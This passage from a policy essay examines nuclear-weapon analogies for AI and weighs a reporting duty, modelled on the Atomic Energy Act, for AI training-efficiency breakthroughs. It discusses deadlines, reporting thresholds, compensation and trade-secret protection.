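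Tooze also suspects that people choose historical analogies for comfort. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) observes that the nuclear arms race is a story in which governments managed the danger. That may explain why officials like the comparison, but it doesn't show whether a particular nuclear rule would suit AI.

In a speech on June 30, 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said it "would not be misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The CIA published the prepared text as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), and The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* confirms that he used the phrase on stage.

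Ratcliffe told an audience of technology companies that the CIA could not wait for a "risk-free approach", and boasted of nearly 400 technology purchases in six months. He was not arguing for tighter control of research. On the same day, the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's two models.

The Energy Department has also used the analogy to argue for speed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to Gibbons. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which the department called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and said the United States will win.

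These officials compare AI to a program for building a weapon quickly, while Mark and Scher compare it to the secrecy law that Congress passed afterwards. Someone could accept one comparison and reject the other. People also disagree about the lessons of the Manhattan Project itself. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) emphasizes talent and steady research funding, which have little to do with secrecy.

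### Reporting without a ban on publishing

Congress could adopt a reporting rule for AI like the one in the Atomic Energy Act, without the Act's secrecy rule. The Act's reporting rule applies even to inventors who don't plan to publish or sell, so an AI version would cover the company with the tenfold saving, which nearly every other arrangement would not cover.

A reporting duty would also be easier to defend in court than a ban. Forcing people to disclose their work can still raise First Amendment questions, but the Justice Department's 1978 opinion on cryptography did not rule out a carefully drafted duty to submit papers. Officials could use a company's report to help it improve its security, look for signs of theft and revise their estimates of what foreign laboratories might soon achieve. They could also ask for a delay, though the company could refuse.

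The reporting deadline would have to be much shorter than the nuclear one. The 1946 Act (copy on the NSA website) set a 60-day deadline. The U.S. Code records that Congress later changed it to 90 days and, in 1961, to 180. If rivals rediscovered the tenfold saving after 90 days, an AI company with a 180-day deadline could report it three months after they had. A 14-day deadline would give officials 76 days before the rivals caught up, but the company might not know in two weeks whether its method worked on a large model.

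It would also be hard to define what companies must report. Suppose the law required them to report any method that cut training compute by at least half. A company could cut compute tenfold through ten improvements of about 21 percent each (0.79^10 ≈ 0.09) without having to report any of them. A rule based on the total reduction over a year would cover this, though companies would argue about how to measure it.

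Officials would have trouble noticing when a company failed to report, because a secret method leaves few public traces. They could inspect records or protect employees who came forward, but a dishonest company could still describe a breakthrough as routine engineering.

Payment might encourage honest reporting. Under the nuclear law, an inventor who files the required report and has no other right to payment may ask for an award, which the government may grant, according to PocketLaw's *Section 2187 compensation awards and royalties*. But in OpenJurist's *Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the court explained that such an award is not "just compensation" and that the inventor must disclose the invention completely to qualify. The inventor therefore gives up the secret before learning whether the government will pay for it.

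A discretionary award would also mean little to a company that saved $900 million on a single training run. The company would care much more about confidentiality because, like the nuclear companies of the 1960s, it would worry that officials might let its secrets reach competitors. Mark and Scher recommend stating clearly that trade secrets in AI licensing reports are exempt from public records requests. This would prevent competitors from getting the secrets through such requests, but it would not stop spies from stealing them.

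A government file of every company's best methods would be an obvious target for theft. Congress could make the file less useful to a thief by requiring companies to submit only a short notice at first and letting cleared experts examine the details at the company. The government would then need enough of these experts to visit quickly.

Companies might also fear that a report would lead to a secrecy order, as some patent applications have. Congress could promise that officials would not use reports to restrict publication, which would make companies more willing to file them. But officials who learned of a catastrophic method would then need the company's cooperation or some other legal basis to prevent its publication. Foreign laboratories would not have to report, so the government would learn much less about the rivals it worries about than about American research.
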